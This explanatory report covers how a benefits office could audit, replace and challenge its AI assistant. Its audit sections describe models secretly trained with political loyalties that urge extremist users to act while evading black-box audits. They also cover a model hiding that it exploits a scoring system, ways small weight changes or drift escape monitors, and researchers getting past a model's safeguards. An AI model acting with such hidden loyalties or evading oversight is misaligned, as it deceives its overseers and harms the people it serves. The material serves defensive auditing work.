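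False alarms are a bigger problem than these scores suggest because real edits are rare. The best result implies that the classifier wrongly flagged about 1.4% of unedited facts. If an office checked 10,000 facts about benefits and someone had edited ten of them, the classifier would find all or nearly all ten but also flag about 138 others. Staff could compare those 148 or so answers with the published rules in a day or two, but they could also compare all 10,000 automatically, which would catch errors from any cause. The classifier is most useful after someone has found a wrong answer and wants to know whether it came from training or from a later edit.

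### Naming and reversing an edit

The same group later tried to identify an edit without a list of suspects. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, describe a method called EditScope that works as follows:

1. The researchers make 600 practice edits and save each altered matrix along with the new answer it contains, such as "Glasgow".
2. They put one altered matrix into the model and feed it five meaningless tokens, which are always the same.
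3. They train the other weights in that layer until the model responds with the inserted answer, and repeat this with the other matrices.
4. They put in a matrix that the model has not seen and read its response.

For ROME edits, the response named the inserted answer 91–99% of the time, depending on the model. It was right at least 87% of the time even for kinds of fact missing from the practice edits.

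To undo an edit, Youssef and colleagues use singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces ordered by strength:

W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each σ is the strength of a piece, and u and v give its directions. If the strongest pieces of the original matrix have strengths of 3, 2 and 1, and an edit adds a piece of strength 10 in a new direction, the edit becomes the strongest piece, and deleting it restores the original matrix. In GPT2-XL, the strongest piece had a similarity of 0.98 out of 1 to the real edit. In Llama 3, the similarity was only 0.20 because the edit was spread over several pieces, so the researchers had to delete about 15.

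The table shows how often each method succeeded. The last column gives the best result for any number of deleted pieces.

| Editing method | Model | Inserted answer named | Original answer restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT2-XL | 99.4% | 94.5% |
| ROME | GPT-J | 97.6% | 80.0% |
| ROME | Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 80.0% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 62.9% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 54.9% |
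| MEMIT | Mistral 7B | 66.2% | 74.8% |
| AlphaEdit | GPT2-XL | 1.9% | 81% |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 2.8% | 64% |

EditScope fails almost completely on edits made with AlphaEdit, a newer method from 2025. AlphaEdit confines its changes to directions that matter little for the model's other knowledge, so the new answer stands out less. Reversing the edit still often works, but it requires deleting 475 pieces from GPT2-XL's edited matrices and 2,162 from Llama 3's.

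An investigator would probably do worse than these figures. Youssef and colleagues chose the best number of pieces to delete by checking the results against the original model's answers, which he would not have. They also started their practice edits from the clean model. An investigator who could download a clean copy could find the change by subtracting the weights. Otherwise, he would have to practise on the altered matrix, which the paper does not test.

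Even a successful trace gives only part of the edited fact. EditScope might reveal that someone had inserted the word "ineligible" but not which allowance it applied to. A separate classifier could predict which of 30 kinds of fact had been edited, such as a person's citizenship or a company's headquarters, but it was right 65% of the time for GPT2-XL and only 27% for Llama 3.

Reversal can also replace one wrong answer with another. GPT2-XL originally placed National Highway 45 in Georgia. An edit changed the answer to Venezuela, and reversing the edit changed it to Mexico. Reversal did not measurably reduce Llama 3's general abilities in six standard tests, so the office could safely use it for diagnosis. The office should still reinstall approved weights before answering any more applicants.

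### Reading the weights of a small network

An investigator who knows exactly what a model should do can look for any departure from that behavior, not only for edited facts. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the printed weights of small networks and a written protocol that the networks were supposed to follow. The networks screened requests for head and neck radiotherapy and had to refer a request to a specialist if any of four rules applied, such as when a dose goal was impossible to meet. Claude could not run code or test the networks.

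The researchers used the training data to plant three kinds of flaw in the network. In the first, one rule applied in training only when a second rule also applied, so the network learned to ignore the first rule. A benefits model could learn a similar shortcut if every applicant in its training data whose income was too high also failed the residence test. The second flaw shifted a dose threshold by 3 gray, the unit of radiation dose. The third was a hidden trigger that sent certain requests straight to automated planning when a tumour-related volume was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres.

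Claude found the shifted threshold with simple arithmetic. A unit in these networks switches on when its weighted input plus a constant, called the bias, rises above zero. With the networks' scaling, a unit that compares the requested spinal cord limit with the lowest achievable dose switches on when the shortfall reaches

−10b / w gray,

where b is the bias and w the weight. With a weight of 1 and a bias of −0.26, the unit ignores any shortfall below 2.6 gray. The first such unit switched on at 2.5 to 2.7 gray in the flawed networks and at about zero in the others that had one.

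Claude identified the broken rule in all 15 networks with an ignored rule or a shifted threshold, but in only one of the three with a hidden trigger. It repaired all 16 networks whose broken rule it identified, changing a median of three of the 433 parameters, and 14 of the repairs left every correct decision unchanged. However, some repairs used very large weights. In 16-bit arithmetic, which many systems use to save time, several repaired networks overflowed and sent every request to automated planning.

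Claude was much less reliable on healthy networks. Of five, it cleared two without being forced to answer and a third only when forced, calling its answer tentative. On the fourth, it raised a false alarm and proposed a repair that made 2,018 correct decisions wrong. It never reached a verdict on the fifth. An office could not use such an auditor to certify that a model is unchanged or correct.

Simpler methods were better than reading the weights at detecting flaws. One method ran all 21 networks in the main test on about 400,000 requests and compared the results with the protocol. This took 0.4 seconds and separated every flawed network from every healthy one. When Claude could send a network up to 150 test requests but not see its weights, it found the ignored rules and the shifted threshold in two to three minutes. Reading the weights took up to tens of minutes, but it provided a small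 repair and an explanation of the flaw, although nobody scored the explanations.

The approach is also far from working on a language model. Printed weights take about ten characters per parameter, so a model with 7 billion parameters would take about 70 billion characters. Nusrat and Nusrat cite an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra compared the weights of two copies of a 270-million-parameter language model and could not tell which one had been trained to agree with its user.

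### Finding hidden objectives and loyalties

An office that rents its model may only be able to send it questions. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much this limits an audit. They used the model described earlier that had learned to exploit flaws in an automatic scoring system and hide that it did so. Four teams investigated it without knowing its objective. The three with access to the weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send questions, did not. The result is suggestive at best, because only one team lacked that access and it may have been less skilled or less lucky.

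Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested the question-only case more thoroughly in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained three Qwen-2.5 models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to be secretly loyal to one politician. If a user already held extreme views and acting on them would help that politician, the model encouraged the user to act. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant. The training data included similar conversations about other politicians, in which the model had to refuse. In tests, the loyal behaviour appeared in about 70% of the intended situations, at most 2.5% of conversations without the extreme views, and at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

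The auditors tried five techniques, such as asking the model directly about its loyalties or writing the start of a confession for it to finish. They ran each technique 30 times per model at several levels of prior knowledge:

| What the auditor knew | Share of attempts that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The situation that triggers the loyalty | 0% |
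| The politician's name | 0–17%, depending on model and technique |

Thirty failures in a row don't prove that a technique never works, since one that succeeds 9% of the time would fail 30 times in a row about 6% of the time. But no technique succeeded on any model at the first three levels.

An auditor who suspects that a model is loyal to a particular person can run a more useful test. When auditors knew both the politician and the trigger, the five techniques revealed loyal behaviour in 18% of attempts with the real politician's name and 4–8% with four other names. Comparisons like this are essential because a model can seem loyal without any loyalty training. In 20 longer conversations led by an automated auditor, the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers 70% of the time before it had received that training. An auditor with no particular person in mind would need 200,000 conversations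 to test 100 possible people in 100 possible situations, with 20 conversations per combination.

Access to the training data helped much more. Lamerton and Roger had a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read 100 random training conversations and rate each from 1 to 5 for concern. When 12.5% of the data promoted the loyalty, Haiku gave seven conversations the top rating, and five were from the harmful set. When the share was about 3%, it gave three the top rating, and one was harmful. The monitor missed many harmful examples, but finding one is enough to start an investigation. An attacker could evade this check with training examples that look innocent individually, which other researchers have shown is possible.

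Lamerton and Roger did not test any method that looks inside the model, so nobody yet knows whether comparing activations would expose these loyalties. The models were deliberately narrow, and the loyalty appeared less reliably in conversations unlike the training data. For the benefits office, the closest equivalent would be a model trained to discourage claims from people of one nationality. Asking the model whether it is biased would probably reveal little. Sending it claims that differ only in the claimant's nationality would be a much better test, because the office can guess which groups an attacker might target.

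### How small a change can stay hidden

On ordinary conversations, the three loyal models' word probabilities hardly differed from the originals'. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence was below 0.006, so an auditor using everyday questions would have seen almost no change. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* proves that any test of this kind has a blind spot. In the test it considers, an auditor keeps a secret set of questions and measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved. Let δ be the smallest divergence that the auditor can distinguish from hardware noise. Because the probabilities vary continuously with the weights, there is always some distance r above zero such that

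‖ΔW‖ < r implies divergence < δ,

where ‖ΔW‖ is the size of the change to the weights. The auditor cannot detect any change smaller than r, whatever its direction.

The proof does not give the size of r, which could be far too small to matter. The paper's simulation of this blind spot used a classifier with 24 parameters and a δ of 0.001. The test missed all 20 random weight changes of size 0.01 and caught all 20 of size 0.05. The paper also argues informally that the blind spot should be large in models with billions of parameters, because a few test answers carry too little information to determine all the weights. But it acknowledges that this doesn't prove that any harmful change would go undetected.

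The same continuity also limits the harm, since a small enough change to the weights would barely alter the applicant's answer either. A change that has little effect on the test questions but a large effect on hers is more dangerous. The loyal models show that this can happen, but the theorem doesn't measure it. A better set of questions would reduce this risk if it stayed secret, but a company that learned the questions could preserve the model's answers to them and change others.

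The limit applies only to tests of a model's answers. If the auditor has a hash of the approved weights and can hash the current ones, he will detect a change of any size. The paper therefore recommends combining continuous tests with periodic inspections of the weights, at intervals of at most

tolerated change / fastest hidden change per day.

If the office tolerates a total change of 0.01 and assumes that a company could hide 0.002 a day, it should inspect every five days. The daily figure is a guess, and a company that hides its updates has no reason to help the office improve it.

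Models that learn continuously give a dishonest company another way to hide changes. Their weights move randomly during training, and a small deliberate drift can get lost in that movement. The time needed to detect a drift of size μ in random movement of size σ grows in proportion to

σ² / μ².

If the company doubles the randomness, an auditor who would have needed ten days needs 40. Measuring more often doesn't help, because only a longer period separates a steady drift from random movement. This assumes that the auditor sees the model's movement but does not know which changes the company approved. If an office's model should not change between approvals, any movement between them is suspicious.

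Nusrat and Nusrat cite cryptographic work showing that an attacker can build a hidden trigger that no efficient inspection of the weights will reveal. The strongest proof, from 2022, relies on standard cryptographic assumptions. For an auditor who can read the weights, it covers only certain simple kinds of network, so it doesn't establish that every language model can hide such a trigger. An auditor with an approved copy could still detect that the weights had changed, even if he couldn't work out what the change did.

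Inspecting weights works only if the company hands over the model it actually uses. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* describes a company that reports on one model while blending in answers from another. Protected hardware can expose the second model if every answer needs a hardware signature, but the company could still alter answers after they leave the hardware, without invalidating the signatures on the originals. The investigator should therefore send some test questions through the website that applicants use and compare the replies with the signed ones.

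## How can a service avoid depending on a single model?

If an investigator finds that someone has tampered with the office's model, the office should stop using it, but it can only do so if something else can answer applicants. A supplier or a government can also withdraw a model at short notice. A spare model helps in both cases, but not when the usual model is running normally and giving everyone who asks about the allowance the same wrong answer. To catch that mistake, the office has to routinely compare the model's answers with those of a second model that doesn't make the same mistake.

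### Two withdrawals in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and had to withdraw it three days later. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a US government order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

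The government acted after Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor, since less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique but also flags more harmless coding requests, so more of those requests now go to Opus 4.8. An office that had tested Fable 5 on 10 June would therefore have needed to test it again in July.

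Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several companies, got much more warning. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced that OpenAI would stop supplying models on 12 November and would provide no new ones before then. OpenAI said that Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before, so it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. OpenAI's contract with Cursor let it cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership, and it gave the longest notice the contract provided, 76 days.

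OpenAI did not cut off Cursor's access to its models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that when the deadline arrived, OpenAI extended it, and that OpenAI announced a new agreement on 2 December. SpaceX had renamed the tool Grok Build that week. The tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, and the agreement adds protections on how SpaceX can use the models' outputs. The companies did not disclose the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

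Cursor could probably have coped with losing OpenAI's models. Its chief executive said they handled about 5% of user traffic, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition*. Developers who wanted those models could also have connected their own OpenAI accounts at standard prices.

These cases call for different fallbacks. Anthropic's other models kept working in June, so a customer could have switched to one of them without finding a new supplier. A dispute like Cursor's can cut a customer off from everything a company sells, so the fallback has to come from another company. A long notice period in the contract would have helped in a commercial dispute, but not against a government order that took effect immediately.

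### Preparing a fallback

A common interface makes it easier to change models. The office's assistant sends every question in one format, and a layer of software translates it for whichever model is in use. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) used such a layer, a gateway called OpenRouter, to put the same legal questions to 15 models. If a gateway fails, however, every model behind it becomes unavailable, so the office should also have direct accounts with its main and spare suppliers.

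The interface can send the same questions to a new model, but it does not make that model behave like the old one. Silicon Sands News (2026), a newsletter for investors, points out that a model becomes harder to leave as an organisation builds prompts, adapters, retrieval indexes, tool descriptions and test results around it. Some of these don't transfer at all.

| Part | Problem when the model changes | What the office should keep |
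|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The new model may ignore an instruction or apply it too widely | Test questions showing what each instruction should achieve |
| Adapter | It fits only the weights it was trained with | The training examples, to make a new adapter |
| Retrieval index | A different search model can't read the old numerical codes | The original pages and the settings used to index them |
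| Tools | The new model may expect another format or fill in fields differently | Plain descriptions of each tool and its permissions |
| Case history | The supplier may hold it in its own format | A regular export that other software can read |

Silicon Sands News suggests measuring how many days an organisation needs to move a working service to another family of models at acceptable quality, and checking whether it has ever tried. The newsletter claims that most firms don't know the answer, but has no data on how they perform. A benefits office can still compare its own number with the supplier's notice period. An office that needs 40 days to switch and has a right to 30 days' notice should expect ten days without an assistant.

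The office can compare the two models by running the same test questions on both after every change to its prompt or index. It can also send perhaps 1% of ordinary questions to the spare all year, which would reveal problems such as an expired password or a changed format before an emergency. A full rehearsal, with the main model switched off for a day, would show whether the spare can handle the normal number of questions. Each answer's provenance record must name the model that replied, or an investigator might waste time examining the wrong one.

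An open model running on the office's own machines is the hardest kind to withdraw, because the office already has the file. But Silicon Sands News warns that the office then has to pay for processors, security updates, testing and specialist staff. A hosted model from another country avoids those costs but may be no safer. The newsletter cites a Reuters report that, weeks after the Fable 5 suspension, Chinese officials were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. It adds that the Commerce Department kept the power to reimpose its controls.

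If every model is unavailable, staff have to answer questions themselves. Suppose the office receives 5,000 questions a day and has 50 officials who can each answer 40 a day. The backlog would grow by 3,000 questions a day and reach 54,000 after an 18-day outage. The office should decide in advance which cases come first, such as people whose payments have stopped or whose deadline is near. Everyone else should get the published guidance and a date for a reply. Staff also need a way to search the guidance without the assistant, and enough practice to use it.

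### Second answers and voting

Redundancy of this kind keeps the service running, but the applicant's problem was that the service ran and gave her a wrong answer. Suppose the office now asks three models whether she is eligible and sends her whichever answer at least two of them give. Each model is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two models err or all three do:

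3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

Voting would reduce the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. But suppose 5% of questions mislead all three models, perhaps because the guidance is badly worded. Each model is still wrong 10% of the time overall, so its error rate e on the other questions must satisfy

0.05 + 0.95e = 0.10,

which makes e about 0.053. If errors on those other questions are independent, the majority is wrong in

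0.05 + 0.95 × (3e²(1 − e) + e³) ≈ 0.058

of cases. Voting now removes less than half of the errors, even though every model is as accurate as before.

The office could instead send an answer only when all three models agree, and pass disagreements to a member of staff. The table compares the two situations.

| Outcome | Independent errors | Shared failures on 5% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is wrong | 2.8% | 5.8% |
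| Models disagree | 27.0% | 14.2% |
| All three agree on the wrong answer | 0.1% | 5.0% |

If a service answered 5,000 questions a day and its models made independent errors, staff would have to check 1,350 cases, and only five wrong answers would get past them. If the models shared failures, staff would check about 710 cases, and roughly 250 wrong answers would go out because all the models agreed on them. The models would disagree less often, which a manager could easily mistake for better performance.

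A third model adds little here if the models' errors are correlated. Under the same assumptions, two models would agree on a wrong answer in 5.3% of cases, compared with 5.0% for three. The office might do better spending the money on a different source of evidence, such as a program that applies the written eligibility rules directly, or on more staff to check cases.

The second model also has to produce its answer separately. It may accept the first answer after seeing it, and both models may apply the rule for the wrong allowance if they receive the same retrieved passages. The office should give the second model the applicant's original question and passages from a new search, ideally run with different search software.

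Asking every question three times roughly triples the cost, so the office might seek a second answer only when the first is that an applicant doesn't qualify. This might catch the applicant's mistake, but it would miss answers that wrongly suggest people qualify, such as GOV.UK Chat's claim that tax-free childcare has no income limit.

### How often models fail together

Long before language models existed, engineers learned not to assume that separately written programs fail independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of the same program from one specification. On a million test inputs, several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, because different programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult parts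 of the problem.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for the same effect in language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions from Helm, a set of test results published by Stanford. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

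Models from the same company or with a shared underlying design agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even when from different companies. One explanation is that leading models are converging in what they learn. Another is that accurate models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors are on questions with one especially tempting wrong option. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong options alike and can't separate these explanations.

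An office with a yes-or-no question also needs a different statistic, because two models that both answer such a question wrongly always agree. It needs to know how often both are wrong, which depends on its own questions.

Manrique and colleagues' evidence is closer to the applicant's case because they tested knowledge of national law. They had 15 models answer 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law without searching for sources. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure is for groups of failing models, so it may not be directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' 60% for pairs.

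A majority vote of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 90.5%. The vote still beat the models' average accuracy of about 75% by almost ten points, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help is too strong. Voting can help an office that doesn't know which model is best for its questions. But 15 independent models that were each right 75% of the time would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time, so correlated errors removed much of the possible benefit.

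At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When most models choose the same wrong option, voting can't recover the right answer, but a person might if the office shows them the minority answer and its source. Some shared failures came from missing information, not from how the models were built. Several questions depended on a document that no model received, and another on a 2024 court ruling that was probably too recent for the models' training data. Three models asked about a benefit rule that changed last week would all fail for the same reason unless they had access to the new rule.

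Questions that every model gets wrong can be fairly common on harder tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 older models and found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all of them got wrong. The share of models choosing the most popular wrong answer ranged from about what chance would produce to 100%.

Models also give similar answers to requests that have no single correct answer. In the 2025 study *Artificial Hivemind*, Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, and most of the answers compared it to a river or a weaver. Kim and colleagues cite a separate study of creative tasks in which models' responses resembled one another much more than people's did. For the benefits office, a shared slant in advice may be harder to notice than a shared factual mistake. If all three models tend to recommend waiting instead of appealing, their agreement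 gives applicants no reason to question the advice.

### When many organisations use the same model

Economists call widespread reliance on one system algorithmic monoculture. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that this reliance can lower the overall quality of decisions even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

A simplified version of the argument has two employers and three applicants, one of whom is clearly the best. A coin toss decides which employer hires first, and the other then chooses from the remaining two applicants. Each employer can use its own reviewer, who ranks the applicants correctly 70% of the time and randomly otherwise. Or it can use an algorithm that ranks them correctly 80% of the time and randomly otherwise, but gives both employers the same ranking.

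With separate reviewers, both employers miss the best applicant only if both rankings are random, the first employer passes her over, and the second does too:

0.3 × 0.3 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 3%.

With the shared algorithm, they miss her whenever the ranking is random and happens to put her last:

0.2 × 1/3 ≈ 6.7%.

The more accurate method loses the best applicant more than twice as often because the second employer has no fresh judgement to correct the mistake. Yet each employer still has a reason to use it:

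| What the employers use | One employer's chance of hiring the best applicant |
|---|---|
| Both use their own reviewers | 48.5% |
| This employer uses the algorithm, the other its reviewer | 52.3% |
| Both use the algorithm | 46.7% |
| This employer uses its reviewer, the other the algorithm | 45.7% |

Each employer improves its odds by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other does, but if both switch, both end up worse off than when they started. Different numbers can reverse this result, and a much more accurate algorithm would be worth sharing.

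Kim and colleagues tested these predictions in simulated job markets with real CVs and job descriptions. In one test, each employer interviewed its top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each employer used a randomly selected language model, about 20% received none. If all 20 used the same model, they would interview the same quarter of applicants and reject the other 75%. Some of these rejections would be correct, because some applicants would be poor candidates.

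When Kim and colleagues also limited each employer to one hire, the best-qualified applicants were less likely to get a job if all employers shared one model than under any other arrangement that used language models. Employers did better with the latest model from each company than with a random mix, because the latest models' accuracy made up for their more similar errors. People hired in a market with one shared model tended to get jobs they preferred, since several employers wanted the same few applicants.

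Kleinberg and Raghavan's result does not transfer directly from jobs to benefits claims, because one person's allowance doesn't normally use up another's. The exclusion problem still applies, however. If the benefits office, the applicant's adviser and a legal helpline all consult the same model, she may hear three times that she is ineligible and reasonably conclude that it must be true, even though all three answers effectively came from one source.

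### Buying from several suppliers

In a more extreme case, a single supplier's model could give someone control over important institutions. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from multiple independent providers. It recommends the same for military AI, and adds that no single person should direct enough military systems to stage a coup. The report is about AI much more capable than today's, which could replace soldiers and officials whose cooperation a coup leader would otherwise need.

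Existing audits can easily miss a secret loyalty in a model, and if one company's models ran every department, that loyalty would affect them all. With three independent suppliers, a conspirator would have to corrupt each one or overcome the systems that had not been corrupted.

Using more suppliers also gives an attacker more places to get in. If each of three suppliers has an independent 2% chance of being compromised, the chance that all three are is 0.0008%, but the chance that at least one is rises to 5.9%. Using several suppliers therefore helps when one compromised model can do little alone, for example because another has to approve its decisions, but makes things worse when any one of them can leak the whole case database. Forethought also notes that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when they could stop other forces from intervening, so splitting military contracts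 would offer limited protection unless the other systems could resist the compromised ones.

The benefits office could reduce this risk by giving each supplier only the data it needs. The second model can check eligibility from the relevant facts without the applicant's name or address, and the office doesn't need to give it the ability to change her case.

Using several models also makes decisions less consistent. Two people in identical circumstances could get different answers because one of them asked during an outage, when the spare model was in use. The office can limit this by holding the spare to the same eligibility tests and by rechecking its refusals once the main model is back. Perfect consistency shouldn't be the aim, though, because a single model can consistently refuse everyone who qualifies.

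Some products that appear to be different are built on the same model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, and the order in June covered both. Manrique and colleagues' comparison includes Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and NVIDIA's Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B as two models from two companies, but both belong to the Llama 3.3 family. Silicon Sands News cites a US government commission's finding that people had built more than 100,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family by March 2026.

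The connection between two models isn't always public. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no stated relationship between the two. Training one model on another's outputs might also pass on errors, even if the models have different names.

The office should therefore test candidates for its second model, as well as ask where they came from. Suppose it has 1,000 old yes-or-no questions with verified answers, and its main model gets 100 wrong. Candidate A also gets 100 wrong, 50 of them the same ones. Candidate B gets 140 wrong but shares only 20 with the main model. Although B is less accurate, comparing its answers with the main model's would leave only 20 of the main model's errors undetected, compared with 50 for A. Staff would have more work with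 B, because the two models would disagree on 200 questions instead of 100. The office should repeat the test when either supplier updates its model.

### Rules on concentration

Financial regulators have dealt with dependence on a few technology suppliers for longer than AI regulators have. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Before a firm signs a contract for IT services that support an important function, it must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether it would be giving that supplier too much of its business. It must also have an exit plan. The law does not cap the share of work that one AI model may do or require firms to measure whether different models make the same mistakes.

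In 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies in memorandum M-25-22 to guard against being locked in to one AI vendor, including by making sure they can move their data. Following this guidance makes it easier for an agency to leave a vendor, but the agency could still run a service on a single model.

European rules on switching between cloud services have a similar limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026), they protect customers who leave a provider but not those whose provider stops serving them. The benefits office would need to cover that case in its own contract. The contract should require notice longer than the office's tested replacement time, continued access to old records after the service ends, and an explicit limit on the supplier's right to cancel if either organisation changes ownership.

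## How can a user's challenge reach a person who can change the outcome?

The applicant now has good evidence that the assistant was wrong, but only an official can award her the allowance. She still won't receive it if her complaint goes to a help desk that can apologise for the answer but not change it. The office needs a way to send her challenge, meaning her formal objection to the answer, to someone with the authority to overrule it.

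### From objection to reversal

Suppose the office closed her enquiry as soon as the assistant called her ineligible, so no official ever considered it. With her adviser's help, she now challenges the answer:

1. She sends the office a copy of the answer and explains that the rules do not exclude people who receive her other benefit. The office gives her a case number and a date by which it will reply.
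2. The office finds her provenance record and stops the routine deletion of that record, the old prompt and the old retrieval index.
3. A clerk asks whether the delay is causing her hardship. She is behind with her rent, so the clerk marks the case urgent.
4. A reviewer who had no part in the original answer or in writing the assistant's prompt reads her circumstances and the eligibility rules, and concludes that she qualifies.
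5. The reviewer opens the change log. Two days before the applicant asked her question, an official had added the line "Warn applicants that receiving another benefit may affect a claim" to the system prompt. The tests at the time included no question about this allowance.
6. A technician puts her question to the assistant 20 times with each version of the prompt. The new version calls her ineligible 14 times and the old version once, so the added line very probably caused the error.
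7. The office reverses the outcome, treats the date of her question as the date of her claim, and pays four months' arrears.
8. The office reinstalls the earlier prompt and searches its log for other people who may have received the same wrong answer.

The reviewer settles her entitlement in step 4, before anyone knows what went wrong. Her entitlement depends only on the rules and her circumstances, so the office shouldn't make her wait for the technical investigation.

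The last step can help far more people than the first seven. The extra line was live for about 120 days, during which the assistant answered 600,000 questions. Suppose the log shows that 900 of them came from people who asked about this allowance and mentioned another benefit, and that the assistant told 240 of these people they were ineligible. Checking those 240 cases at 15 minutes each would take 60 hours. Most of the 240 don't know they have anything to challenge, so the office has to contact them. It can't reach people who didn't give a name, so it should also publish a notice.

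An agency can correct individual cases yet keep using the method that caused the errors, as happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme. The scheme calculated welfare debts by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over the year, even if they had worked for only part of it. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that debts calculated this way had no legal basis. The government did not appeal his rulings, the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the scheme continued until late 2019.

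### A framework for contestable AI

Researchers call an AI system contestable if, throughout its life, people can challenge it and it can change in response. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) reviews research published between 2016 and 2021 and identifies five features that such a system needs. The table applies them to the benefits office.

| Feature | What it could mean for the applicant |
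|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | A second system, run by another organisation, checks refusals and passes disagreements to a person |
| Interactive control | An official can correct the assistant's answer or add a fact that it lacked |
| Explanations | She learns that a machine produced the answer, which rule it applied, why the office thinks the rule is right and how to object |
| Human review and intervention requests | She can argue her case with someone who can change the outcome |
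| Tools for scrutiny | Her adviser can read how the office built and tested the system, and how often it makes mistakes |

The framework also includes six practices for the organisation. Before buying an assistant, the office would decide what people can contest and who is accountable. It would involve claimants in the design and test the system during development. After release, it would monitor the system, using successful challenges as evidence of faults. It would train the people who use the system and give outside bodies a role in supervising it.

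Alfrink and colleagues require a reviewer with both the authority and the ability to change the earlier decision, and a review in which the two sides can exchange arguments. If the office replies that its database shows another benefit, the applicant should be able to answer that the rules permit it. A form that collects her complaint and returns a standard letter doesn't meet these requirements. A fully automated reply doesn't either, because software can report how it reached a result but can't justify it to her.

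The framework is a useful checklist, but it is based on reading other people's proposals rather than trying them out. Two years later, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2024) acknowledged in *Envisioning Contestability Loops* that researchers had evaluated little of this knowledge with practitioners.

### Choices in the design of the route

The office first has to decide who may object. The applicant might not have found the mistake without her adviser, so he should be able to file on her behalf. Groups also need a way to complain, because one person rarely sees a pattern. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained about Uber on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French data protection regulator. A single driver would have known only that Uber had suspended his own account. Alfrink and colleagues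 suggest publishing individual appeals so that people can compare their treatment and find others in the same position.

A short time limit for objections can shut out valid challenges. Claimants in Britain normally have one month to ask for a benefit decision to be reconsidered, although officials can accept late requests for up to 13 months. The applicant didn't learn of the mistake until the fourth month, so a strict one-month limit would have excluded her. The limit could instead run from the day she had reason to doubt the answer, with a final cut-off that matches how long the office keeps its records. The office also needs a deadline, perhaps five working days for urgent cases and 20 for others. If it misses the deadline, the case should go automatically to an outside body, so that the office can't save money by delaying.

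Whether a challenge suspends the decision depends partly on what the person stands to lose. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state must offer a hearing before it stops someone's welfare payments. A refused applicant has no payments to protect, so suspending the refusal would mean paying her provisionally. Suppose the allowance is £60 a week, reviews take four weeks and 30% of challenges succeed. Paying 100 challengers during their reviews costs £24,000, of which £16,800 goes to people who don't qualify. If the office pays none of them, 30 eligible people each go without £240 over the four weeks. The office could limit provisional payments to people facing serious hardship and promise not to reclaim money from anyone who applied honestly.

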